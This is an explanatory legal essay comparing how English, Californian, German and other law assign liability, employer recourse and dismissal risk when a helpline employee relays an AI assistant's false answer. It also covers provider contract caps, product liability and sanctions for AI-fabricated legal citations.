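The ruling supports a misled customer's case less than it may seem to. The false statement was about the publisher, which had not relied on it, and the court granted a temporary order rather than damages. German law normally requires fault for damages but not for such an order. Google also both provided and deployed the model, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a provider and a deploying firm. DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reported that Google would appeal.

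German law is more lenient towards employers than English law in one respect. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, a firm can avoid liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it selected and supervised the employee with care. That defence does not apply when the employee was performing the firm's contract with the victim. But for claims outside a contract, it may matter a good deal whether a court treats a false answer as the firm's own or the employee's.

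### Treating the AI as the firm's agent

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them as such. A company is already liable for the inaccuracies of writers it hires, and it has to honour contracts that its human agents sign in its name. If using AI excused a company in the same situations, firms would have a reason to replace people with AI merely to escape liability. Schneier and Sanders accept that their rule would make some AI services unprofitable, and think that untrustworthy services deserve to become unprofitable.

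The argument about incentives is persuasive, but an agent in law is a person, and the taskforce's conclusion on vicarious liability rules out treating an AI as one for that purpose. A legislature could change this, and courts can reach much the same result without calling the AI an agent, as the Canadian tribunal did by treating the chatbot as part of the website.

An employer is not vicariously liable for an employee's reasonable mistake, so treating the assistant like an employee would still require a way to decide whether its answer was careless. One possible test is whether a person who gave the same answer, with the same documents available, would have been negligent. Someone who had the policy open and said that it covered garden walls probably would have been. Under that test, the insurer would pay for many errors that no human could have prevented at reasonable cost. Making it pay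 for every error would be stricter than the rule for human staff and would need a separate justification.

It can also be unclear who deployed the AI. When an employee uses a forbidden chatbot on a personal phone, the employee has arguably deployed it, and the rule could then place liability on the person with the least money. Schneier and Sanders mainly discuss AI that speaks to the public directly, where this problem doesn't arise. To cover relayed errors, the rule would need to treat a tool used for the firm's work as the firm's own.

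The rule could also leave firms paying for faults they can't correct. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers and deployers as a "squeezed middle" because they are more likely than the model's developer to be liable for negligence, but may be unable to pass that liability on by contract. This is a reason to let them recover from the model provider, but the caller should still be compensated.

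### When one party pays everybody's share

When several parties are at fault for the same loss, proportionate liability makes each pay only its own share, while joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole recoverable loss from any one of them, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant who was 1% at fault. Proportionate liability would avoid this harsh-looking result, but would leave the victim with only $1,000 if the other defendant had no money.

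Many American states combine the two rules. In Pennsylvania, a defendant usually pays only its own share, but one that is at least 60% liable may have to pay all the damages. This made the employee's share decisive in *Spencer*. The jury put 19% of the fault on Johnson, 45% on the union and 36% on the husband, and set the damages at about $12.98 million.

| How the court treats the union | Share of fault | Most the union could owe, before interest |
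|---|---|---|
| Liable only for its own negligence | 45% | $5.84 million |
| Also liable for Johnson's, with no 60% rule | 64% | $8.31 million |
| Also liable for Johnson's, under the 60% rule | 64% | $12.98 million |

The trial judge made the union liable only for its own 45%. The Superior Court reversed and made the union liable for the whole sum. Johnson's share was about $2.47 million, but adding it to the union's share increased the union's liability by $7.14 million, because the union also had to cover the husband's share.

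Nobody asked the jury whether Johnson was acting in the course of her job, which was doubtful on the evening of a family gathering. White and Williams' *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Suggests a New Limitation* explains that the court blamed the union for not requesting a separate question on this. An insurer would find this harder to dispute, because a helpline employee answering a call is plainly at work. The court also suggested that the usual limit does not apply when the victim was blameless. McKenzie (2021), in *The Fair Share Act in Spencer Is Not the Law*, calls this suggestion dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts.

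Under Pennsylvania's threshold, the insurer would gain more by blaming the model provider than by blaming its own employee. Suppose a jury put 20% of the fault for the £4,000 loss on the employee, 45% on the insurer and 35% on the provider. The insurer would answer for its employee's share as well as its own, a total of 65%, and the caller could collect all £4,000 from it. If the jury moved 10 points from the insurer to the provider, the insurer would answer for 55% and owe £2,200. Moving those points to the employee instead would save the insurer nothing, because its total would still be 65%.

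According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law takes the proportionate approach to discrimination claims about important decisions that automated systems influenced. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This protects a deployer from paying for the developer's mistakes, but the victim may have to pursue both.

English law generally has no threshold like Pennsylvania's. If the insurer and the model provider are both liable for the same loss, the caller can collect all of it from the insurer, even if the provider was mostly to blame. The insurer can then seek a contribution from anyone else liable for that loss, possibly including its own employee.

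## Whether the employer can pass the loss on to the worker

The helpline employee may bear the loss even if the caller never sues them. The insurer could repay the caller and claim the £4,000 back from the employee, which lawyers call recourse, or it could dismiss the employee. England, California and Germany have very different rules on recourse. Dismissal probably matters more, because an employer can dismiss someone far more easily than it can sue them.

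### England: a right that employers rarely use

In January 1949 a lorry driver named Lister reversed in a yard and knocked down his father, who worked for the same company. The father won £1,600 and costs from the company, which was vicariously liable for the son's carelessness. The company's insurers paid, then sued the son without the company's consent.

In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held a driver liable to his employer for the loss. All the judges agreed that an employee owes the employer a contractual duty to take care at work. By three to two, they refused to read into the contract a promise that the employer would protect the driver through insurance. LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice*, updated in March 2026, describes the case as still good law.

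The contractual duty matters for relayed errors because the employee owes it to the employer. An English firm can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim, and the helpline employee probably owed the caller no duty. But the insurer could argue that the employee broke the employment contract by answering carelessly. In theory, it could then demand the whole £4,000, about six weeks' pay before tax at £18 an hour.

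English employers hardly ever pass the loss on to the worker. A government committee looked for examples after the judgment, and its report, the Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), lists only a handful. In one, a court in Sunderland ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would take more than nine years. In another, the employer won over £9,000 from a driver, but its real aim was to make the driver's insurers pay.

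The committee thought that no reasonable employer would charge staff for occasional carelessness. After serious misconduct, the employer had "probably got rid of his employee, and not wasted time" on a claim. Employers and insurers also knew that suing staff would damage industrial relations. In 1953 a group of insurers had agreed not to sue a policyholder's employees without the policyholder's consent, except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. That agreement covered only injuries to fellow employees, so it would not have helped an employee whose mistake cost a customer money.

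The insurer's own fault would also weaken its claim. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a hospital board recovered only part of the damages from an inexperienced doctor it had failed to supervise properly. A firm that allows workers six minutes for a call and then blames them for not opening the policy is in a similar position.

The committee considered a law to protect employees from all such claims but did not recommend one, partly because it thought victims should still be able to sue the employee if the employer was insolvent. Babb, the surveyor whose firm had closed, was later sued in roughly those circumstances.

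### California: the employer covers losses from the job

Section 2802 of the California Labor Code largely reverses the English position. An employer must indemnify its employee for "all necessary expenditures or losses" that follow directly from doing the job or obeying the employer's directions. If the caller somehow won £4,000 from the helpline employee, the employee could claim it from the insurer. Under Section 2800, an employer must also always cover an employee's losses caused by the employer's lack of ordinary care, which could include setting an unreasonable time limit.

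The statute is also relevant when an employer tries to recover money less formally. The law firm LCW describes an appeal by a retail worker who alleged that the store treated routine mistakes, such as accepting a fraudulent return, as theft and intimidated employees into signing promissory notes for the company's losses. The court had to consider whether this could support a claim under section 2802. A helpline employee under pressure to sign a repayment agreement for the garden wall would have a similar argument.

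The word "necessary" leaves some doubt about losses that an employee could easily have avoided. Section 2865 also makes employees liable to their employer for a "culpable degree of negligence". An employee who ignored a clear instruction to check would therefore be less protected than one who ran out of time to check.

Defending a claim can be expensive even for an employee who wins. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), an employee who successfully sues for indemnification can recover reasonable legal fees. But the law firm Littler reports that a California appeals court refused to make such fees automatic when an employer had sued its employee.

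### Germany: payment depends on the degree of fault

German judges, not legislators, created the limits on what an employer can recover. Lelley and Ahmed (2024) trace them to decisions of the Federal Labour Court in 1957 and 1994, which built on the ordinary rule that a claimant's own share of responsibility reduces the damages. The usual justification is that employees follow instructions in surroundings that the employer largely designs and controls (Haftpflichtkasse, *Fach Informationsdienst*, 2015). This reasoning is close to Elish's view that responsibility should match control, although the courts developed it long before workers used AI assistants.

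An employee who was only slightly negligent pays nothing. Universität Siegen teaching material defines slight negligence as a minor, easily excusable lapse that could happen to any employee. Relaying an answer under a six-minute limit, from an assistant that is right 199 times in 200, seems to fit that definition.

With ordinary negligence, employer and employee share the loss. Arbeitskammer's *Haftungsrechtliche Fragen*, a guide from a German chamber of employees, puts the employee's share at no more than half as a rule. One of its examples is entering the wrong measurements when cutting a workpiece, which is similar to reading out the wrong policy terms. According to the railway union EVG's *Arbeitnehmerhaftung*, the court also considers how large the loss is compared with the employee's pay, and whether the employer could reasonably have insured against it. Age, family circumstances and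 length of service can also count.

An employee normally has to pay for the whole loss if they were grossly negligent, and always does if they caused it intentionally. The employer has to prove the employee's fault (Universität Potsdam, *A Fall innerbetrieblicher Schadensausgleich*). For a phone call, the employer would probably need a recording and the assistant's logs.

Here is roughly the most that the insurer could recover from the helpline employee in each system:

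| What the employee did | England | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed the answer because there was no time to check | Probably £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Had time to check but didn't | £4,000 | Probably £0 | About £2,000 |
| Ignored a clear instruction and an obvious warning sign | £4,000 | Possibly £4,000 | Usually £4,000 |

England's law looks much the harshest on workers, but it is less harsh in practice because a £4,000 claim would normally go through the small claims procedure, where even the winner usually can't recover lawyers' fees. A German employer that can lawfully claim £2,000 may therefore be more likely to ask for it than an English employer that could claim £4,000.

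### Whether liability insurance pays

An insurer may cover the loss before the employer considers recovering it from the worker. Professional indemnity insurance generally covers careless advice to customers, and unless the policy excludes AI, it should not matter much that an AI assistant drafted the advice. General liability insurance is less useful because it mainly covers injury and property damage, and the caller lost only money.

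Whether a firm is insured against an AI assistant's mistake depends on its policy. Some liability insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London, by contrast, began offering insurance in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

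Insurance doesn't necessarily protect the employee, since the company's insurers pursued Lister. English courts have limited this kind of claim somewhat. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co.* (1973), a contractor had agreed to cover Ford's liability for an accident and then tried to recover the money from the careless Ford employee. The Court of Appeal, by a majority, refused to allow the claim.

### Dismissal can cost more than the original loss

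Suppose the insurer repays the caller and dismisses the employee, who then spends three months without work. At £18 an hour and 37.5 hours a week, the employee loses £8,775 in wages, more than twice the £4,000 the caller lost. None of those wages go to the insurer, so dismissal does not pass its £4,000 loss on to the employee, and the insurer must also recruit and train a replacement.

The law often protects employees less well against the larger loss, that of the job itself. In California, most employees work "at will", so an employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. The insurer might have no right to recover the £4,000 from the employee but still be free to dismiss them over the same phone call. In Great Britain, employees currently need two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. Helpline staff who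 leave or lose their jobs before qualifying would often have no claim.

Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026) cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees in which 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer interviewed for the article, warns against equating this with unfair discipline. Her caution is reasonable because some of the 43% may have skipped a check they had time to make, and others may only have had an awkward conversation with a manager.

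### What makes a dismissal for an AI error fair

Lapointe advises employers to treat AI like any other work tool. If the firm has trained employees and given them a policy, it can discipline someone who pastes a hallucination into a client message without reviewing it. Lapointe distinguishes this from the case of someone who followed the policy, used judgment, checked the information and still made a mistake. Lapointe recommends investigating each case rather than setting fixed penalties for particular mistakes. Stacks Law Firm expects Australian employers to handle misuse of AI like a breach of any other workplace policy.

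The employer's rules on AI use have to tell the employee what to do. An employee who ignores an instruction such as "Read the clause before you tell a caller that they are covered" has little excuse, but "Use AI responsibly" doesn't tell a helpline employee whether to open the policy document on every call. Training matters too, because someone who has never seen the assistant misstate a policy in a confident tone may reasonably take that tone as a sign that the answer is right.

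What an employer can fairly complain about depends partly on whether it approved the tool. An employee who used a forbidden chatbot on a personal phone has broken a rule even if the answer was correct. If the employer supplied the assistant and encouraged staff to use it, the employer can't fault an employee just for relying on the assistant, and has to show that the employee should have checked this particular answer.

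On the helpline, the deciding factor is probably whether employees have time to check the answers. A rule that they must check every answer is not a real rule if the insurer disciplines people who take the time to do it. A fair investigator would ask how often the employee's colleagues open the policy to check an answer. If none of them do, the employee was following the helpline's normal practice.

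It is hard to treat employees consistently because chance plays a large part in who causes a loss. The assistant is wrong in 1 of 200 answers and 1 caller in 4 acts on the answer, so on average one unchecked answer in 800 leads to a loss. Suppose every employee on the helpline relays 800 answers without checking any. About 63% of them will cause at least one loss and the rest will cause none, even though they all worked the same way. If the insurer dismisses only the employees whose callers complained, it is mostly punishing them for bad luck.

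Consistent treatment applies to managers too. If a manager merged a coder's AI-written code, dismissing only the coder is hard to justify unless the firm had told the coder, and not the manager, to test it.

Rubin argues in The Jerusalem Post that who pays could depend on whether the mistake was one person's professional error or the organisation's failure to introduce the tool properly. Most cases will involve some of both, but a tribunal in a dismissal case often has to give a yes-or-no answer and can't easily divide the blame.

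### The Chaoyang case and the Spanish programmer

A Beijing court recently ruled on the dismissal of an employee who had used an AI tool on her managers' recommendation. The insurer in the case accused her of breaching information security, not of relaying a false answer.

The employee, identified only as Ms Wu, was a legal officer at an insurance company. She had compiled a spreadsheet of problems found in company audits, and in July 2024 she uploaded it to an outside AI platform to help her analyse the data and prepare slides. A month later the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its security rules and withheld her bonuses. An arbitration commission annulled the dismissal, and both sides went to the Chaoyang District Court, according to 央视新闻's *把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议* (2026), a report by China's state television.

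The court found the dismissal unlawful. Under the company's own rules, the offence required an intention to leak secrets, but Wu had been trying to work more efficiently. The company's confidentiality rules did not ban outside AI tools, and it had given no training on AI. It also could not prove that the spreadsheet was confidential or that the upload had caused any harm. The court ordered the company to continue Wu's contract and pay her more than 46,000 yuan for lost wages and bonuses. The company appealed and lost.

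The presiding judge, Chai Xu, set out the conditions for such a dismissal in an interview with China Youth Daily (胡, 2026, *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退*). The employer has to show that the employee was at fault, that they broke a clear rule, and that this caused actual damage or a major risk. An employer could more easily meet the last condition after a relayed error such as the garden wall, which cost somebody £4,000. The other two would still protect an employee whose firm recommended the assistant and never told anyone to check its answers.

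Chinese legal scholars have applied similar reasoning to false outputs. In *员工用AI辅助办公，出错谁担责？* (2026), an article in China's Workers' Daily, Zhou Yuan of the Beijing Institute of Technology warns that employees who send hallucinated material to customers without reviewing it could face compensation claims or dismissal. But Zhou also says that firms should not make employees alone bear the risk of gaps in the firm's own management. Zhou wants guidance that separates the systemic risk of a tool the firm provided from the employee's fault in not reviewing its output. He Ping, of Wuhan University of Technology, proposes that a firm should not punish conduct under a rule it had not stated beforehand.

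A clear rule can help the employer a great deal. In Spain, the high court of Castilla y León upheld the dismissal of a programmer who had ignored the company's ban on ChatGPT, and Qué!'s *La Justicia avala el despido por usar ChatGPT* (2026) describes the ban as key to the decision. ADSLZone's *Utilizar ChatGPT en el trabajo puede costarte el empleo* (2026) attributes the outcome to the programmer's combined breaches, so using ChatGPT once might not have been enough to justify dismissal.

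The employers in both cases objected to how the employee had used AI, and neither court had to decide how carefully someone should check an answer. Employers have dismissed people over false outputs, including the paralegal in South Australia and a law clerk in Utah, but an employer's decision to dismiss someone doesn't establish that the dismissal was fair. We can therefore only guess how a tribunal would treat the helpline employee. An employee would seem to have a good case if they had a six-minute limit and no instruction to check, but a much weaker one if they had just attended training on hallucinations.

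### Freelancers and agency workers

Most of these protections apply only to employees. The German limits cover work done under an employment relationship, section 2802 refers to an employer and "his or her employee", and unfair dismissal law generally protects employees. A freelancer who answers the insurer's calls could owe the full £4,000 for ordinary carelessness, and more if they agreed in the contract to cover the client's legal costs. The client can also stop sending work, as King Features did with Buscaglia.

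The difference is partly justified because a genuinely independent freelancer chooses the tools, sets the price and can buy insurance, and so has more control over the risk than an employee does. This argument fails if the firm supplies the assistant and sets the call limit. California partly deals with this by testing whether a contractor is really independent. Seyfarth notes that courts have allowed claims for improper pay deductions where the company had misclassified the worker.

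Agency workers in Britain usually have a contract with the agency and none with the firm whose calls they answer, which makes it harder for the firm to bring a claim like the one against Lister. But the firm can also replace a worker without dismissing anyone, by asking the agency to send somebody else, and the worker may never get an investigation in which to mention the six-minute limit.

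## What the model provider can be made to pay

The insurer could also try to recover the £4,000 from the model provider. It would probably get little or nothing, because a typical contract makes the customer responsible for checking the AI's answers and caps what the provider has to pay. The caller hasn't signed such a contract, but the law protects strangers much better against injury and property damage than against losing money.

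### What providers promise their business customers

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to evaluate the output | The customer, including whether it needs human review | The customer alone |
| Promise that answers are accurate | None | None |
| Most the provider pays | The last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
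| Outsiders' claims that the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Those about its inputs and data, or forbidden uses | Those about its inputs, the AI's outputs or its own applications, or forbidden uses |

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, describes a later version of OpenAI's agreement, dated January 2026, that keeps the twelve-month cap.

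To claim under the contract, the insurer would first have to show that the provider broke a promise. Anthropic supplies its outputs "as is". Its customers accept that factual claims may be false and that nobody should rely on them without checking them independently. They must also give their own users the same warning. The helpline employees are probably users, so the insurer would have to tell them to check every answer, even though it gives them no time to do so.

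OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation in all material respects. The insurer might have a claim if the documentation described a tool for searching files and the tool did not work, but one misread clause about garden walls would be very unlikely to breach that promise.

Even if the insurer could prove a breach, the cap would make the claim nearly worthless. Suppose the insurer pays 2p per answer, and its staff relay 100,000 answers a year without checking them. The assistant is wrong in 500 of those, and 125 callers act on the error and lose £4,000 each, a total of £500,000. The insurer's fees for the year are £2,000, so it could recover at most £2,000, half of one caller's loss. Kingsley Napley (2026), a British law firm, warns that AI contracts frequently limit liability to a fraction of the fees, which would leave the insurer with even less.

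A provider can reasonably reply that it doesn't know what depends on each answer. To cover these losses, it would have to charge the insurer about £5.02 for an answer that now costs 2p. The insurer knows what its callers could lose and can prevent most of those losses with a check that costs £1.20.

### Indemnities for copyright but not for false answers

An indemnity is a promise to cover what the other side has to pay to an outsider. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, extend its indemnity to claims that a business customer's use of an output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI will therefore pay, with some exceptions, if the assistant reproduces a page of somebody's novel, but not if it invents a policy term. One reason may be that a customer can check an answer against its own policy but not against everything in the training data.

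OpenAI's customers also indemnify it in return against claims related to the AI's output. If the caller sued OpenAI over the garden wall and won, OpenAI could arguably recover the damages and its lawyers' fees from the insurer. The twelve-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the insurer might owe OpenAI the full cost of the caller's lawsuit, even though OpenAI might owe the insurer no more than £2,000 for the same false answer.

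Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims about the inputs and data they supply but not claims about outputs alone. An insurer that had given the assistant last year's policy document might still have to pay, because the false answer would come from data the insurer supplied.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Burges Salmon separates the legal freedom to divide risk from how negotiation works in practice, and refers readers to *Risky Business*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The American law firm Honigman writes that AI contracts "heavily favor vendors", leaving the customer with the liability although it has the least control over the technology. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers adds terms on how OpenAI may use their data but keeps the same sentence making the customer solely responsible for accuracy, so an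 ordinary insurer is unlikely to get that sentence removed.

English courts can refuse to enforce unreasonable exclusions in a company's standard terms. That may not help an English insurer, because Irish law governs both agreements for customers in the UK.

### Negligence claims against developers

The caller never agreed to a cap, and could try suing the provider for negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is generally unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that nobody had tested enough. A&O Shearman explains that such a model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

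AI companies have a weak case for calling a helpline an unforeseeable use, because they advertise their models for customer service. They have a better argument that testing was the insurer's responsibility, because only the insurer can test the assistant on its own policies.

Companies that build tools for one narrow purpose are more exposed to liability. The taskforce gives the example of a tool for reading medical scans, whose developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect and that would cause harm. Suppose an insurance software company built the helpline assistant on top of a general-purpose model. It could easily foresee that the assistant might give a wrong answer about a policy and that a caller might lose money as a result. But the employee can detect the error by opening the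 policy, whereas a radiologist has no equally easy way to check for many tumours. The software company would argue this in its defence, and it may not have known about the six-minute limit.

The taskforce also suggests that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman warns that a developer could then reduce its exposure by leaving faults alone. It expects other pressures to outweigh this incentive, because a developer that fails to fix a known fault may breach an existing duty and will probably face more claims.

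All this matters less for the garden wall than for a missed tumour, because the caller lost only money. The caller would generally have to show that the provider had assumed responsibility to them, as Bristows, another law firm, noted of the taskforce's draft. But the caller relied on the insurer and may not have known that the model provider existed. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also thinks that a developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to a chatbot's users. If so, the developer probably isn't making one to a caller who never saw the chatbot either.

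The same obstacle stops the insurer from recovering indirectly, because it can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the caller. A hospital trust has a better chance of claiming one after a faulty diagnostic tool injures a patient, since the tool's developer may owe the patient a duty.

The insurer might do better to sue over what the seller told it. The taskforce thinks that even a company that labels its output as AI-generated and disclaims any review may imply something about how it developed and tested the tool. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, reports that the taskforce's discussion of negligent misrepresentation similarly focuses on who was careless in designing, testing or deploying the chatbot, not merely on whether its output was false. An insurer that bought the assistant because a salesperson quoted an invented error rate would have a real grievance.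 OpenAI tries to limit such claims by stating in its agreement that the agreement replaces all earlier communications between the parties.

### How a human in between protects the provider

The taskforce takes a much stricter view of AI that acts by itself. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability depends largely on how closely people supervised the system, or should have.

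An assistant whose answers go through an employee is not acting autonomously in this sense. The provider can argue that the insurer put the employee there to catch mistakes and that the employee missed this one. It can argue this without knowing whether the employee had any time to check. Elish's moral crumple zone protects a technology's reputation, and here the employee's presence could also protect the provider legally.

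In England, a user who ignores the warnings supplied with an AI system may be partly at fault, but Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce as saying that this "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm". If a provider did owe the insurer a duty and a court put 60% of the responsibility on the insurer for ignoring the warnings, the provider would still owe £1,600 of the £4,000, before any contractual cap. Warnings can protect the provider more if they prevent a duty from arising or, as in an American defamation case, change what a statement means to its reader.

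### The warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

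A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge gave several reasons, each of which was enough to decide the case:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he supplied, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl had other information about the lawsuit.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about those that remained. The judge rejected the argument that it was negligent to release a system known to produce false statements, since this would have made OpenAI liable without fault.
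- Walters had suffered no actual damage.

The warnings therefore helped OpenAI in two ways, by making the statement less believable and by serving as evidence of care. Both arguments are strongest when only the person who saw the warnings reads the false answer. If Riehl had published the accusation as fact, his readers would have seen no warning. OpenAI would then have had to argue that it wasn't responsible for what Riehl did with the output, and a court might well have ruled for it on that ground instead.

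The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Munich court that held Google responsible for its AI Overviews gave much less weight to what users should know about AI errors.

The best-known lawsuits over false outputs come from people or firms that never relied on the AI. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview had wrongly stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company. In March 2026 an American insurer owned by Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a former claimant challenge a settlement with many baseless court filings. That complaint is partly about relayed errors, but the insurer was the one that received them.

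A business that relied on a false answer and wants its money back from the provider generally has to go to arbitration, under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. Arbitration is usually private, so a few firms may have recovered money without anybody hearing about it, but the terms they signed make it unlikely that many have.

### Product liability in the EU and the UK

Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law could therefore provide compensation for AI errors that are nobody's fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, as Clyde & Co point out, expressly includes software and AI systems. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that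 the manufacturer was careless.

The directive would not help the caller with the garden wall. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and its preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. Member states can still protect people against such losses under their other laws.

Suppose instead that the caller asks whether it is safe to relight a boiler, the assistant wrongly says yes, the employee relays this, and the house burns down. The directive covers damage to a home, and it does not let the manufacturer pay the victim less on the grounds that a third party, such as the employee, contributed to the damage. The provider also could not use its contract with the insurer to limit what the victim receives, and could only try to recover some of the money from the insurer afterwards.

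The victim would still have to show that a false answer makes the software defective. The new directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that its model's answer is likewise only information. The victim could reply that a newspaper is a physical object that still works when its advice is wrong, whereas an assistant's purpose is to answer questions. The victim's argument seems stronger, but the courts have not yet had to apply the new directive to a chatbot.

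English law gives victims less. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault, but the taskforce thinks it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. Clyde & Co say that a smart fridge, for example, may fall within the Act, but standalone software probably does not. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review this. Even if Parliament extended the Act to software, the Act would cover only death, injury and damage to private property, so the caller would again get nothing.

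The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but has since dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya note.

### The learned intermediary

American courts have long dealt with products that reach people through an expert. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. The doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the doctor ignores an adequate warning, the patient has a claim against the doctor and usually none against the maker for failing to warn.

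OpenAI's terms for its healthcare product read much like such a warning, telling users to verify the information and not to rely "primarily or solely on the output" when making decisions about a patient. It is uncertain how far courts would extend the doctrine to AI software, but the doctrine fits a doctor or lawyer who relays an error fairly well. It does not fit a helpline employee, who has neither a doctor's training nor the freedom to spend longer on a difficult case.

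The warning also has to be adequate. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after a clinician injected her with an anti-nausea drug and it reached an artery. The label warned about this risk, but a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and held the maker liable, and the US Supreme Court let the verdict stand. A warning that any answer from an AI assistant may be false is accurate, but a jury might find it inadequate too, because it doesn't help a worker identify which answers are false.

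### American statutes and bills

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, builds on the same idea. It would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish details of how they designed and tested the model, and document its limitations for professionals. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed fraud. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it isn't passed by early January 2027.

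The RISE Act would give professionals better information, but if they relied on it and still missed an error, they would have to pay any damages alone. The helpline employee is not a licensed professional, so the Act would probably not protect the provider in the garden wall case.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A provider facing a claim over an error that an employee relayed would hardly need the autonomy defence, because it can argue that the employee should have checked.

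Colorado's 2026 law on relative fault, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as replacing the state's earlier AI Act, makes a developer liable for its share of the fault, but only in discrimination claims. It does not cover a wrong answer about a garden wall. If a bank relayed a biased AI recommendation and a court assigned the developer 70% of the fault for a $10,000 loss, the developer would owe $7,000.

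The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. That wording fits an AI agent that deletes a stranger's files. It is less clear that a false answer counts as an action against the caller when an employee decided to pass it on.

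## How courts divide blame for fabricated legal citations

Judges have often had to decide who should answer for the error when a lawyer's filing cites a case that an AI invented. A fabricated citation is unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up the case and find that it doesn't exist. A named lawyer has signed the filing, and the other side has a motive to check it. The judge then usually explains in writing why one person deserves a penalty and another doesn't, whereas nobody writes a comparable explanation for a wrong answer on a helpline.

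### The duty behind the signature

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a filing in an American federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its legal arguments. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of AI-fabricated citations, wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The test is objective, so a lawyer can break the rule while honestly believing that a fabricated case is real.

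In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that judges could sanction only the individual who signed a court filing, not the firm, because the rule was meant to give signers a personal responsibility they could not delegate. Since a 1993 amendment, a firm has been jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee unless there are exceptional circumstances.

Judges can also punish misconduct under their inherent power, which does not depend on any written rule. They need more proof to use it, because they must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith or in a way that amounts to it.

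English lawyers owe the court a duty not to mislead it, which overrides their duty to the client. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court said that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. A judge can make careless lawyers pay the costs they have wasted, refer them to their regulator or, in serious cases, start contempt proceedings.

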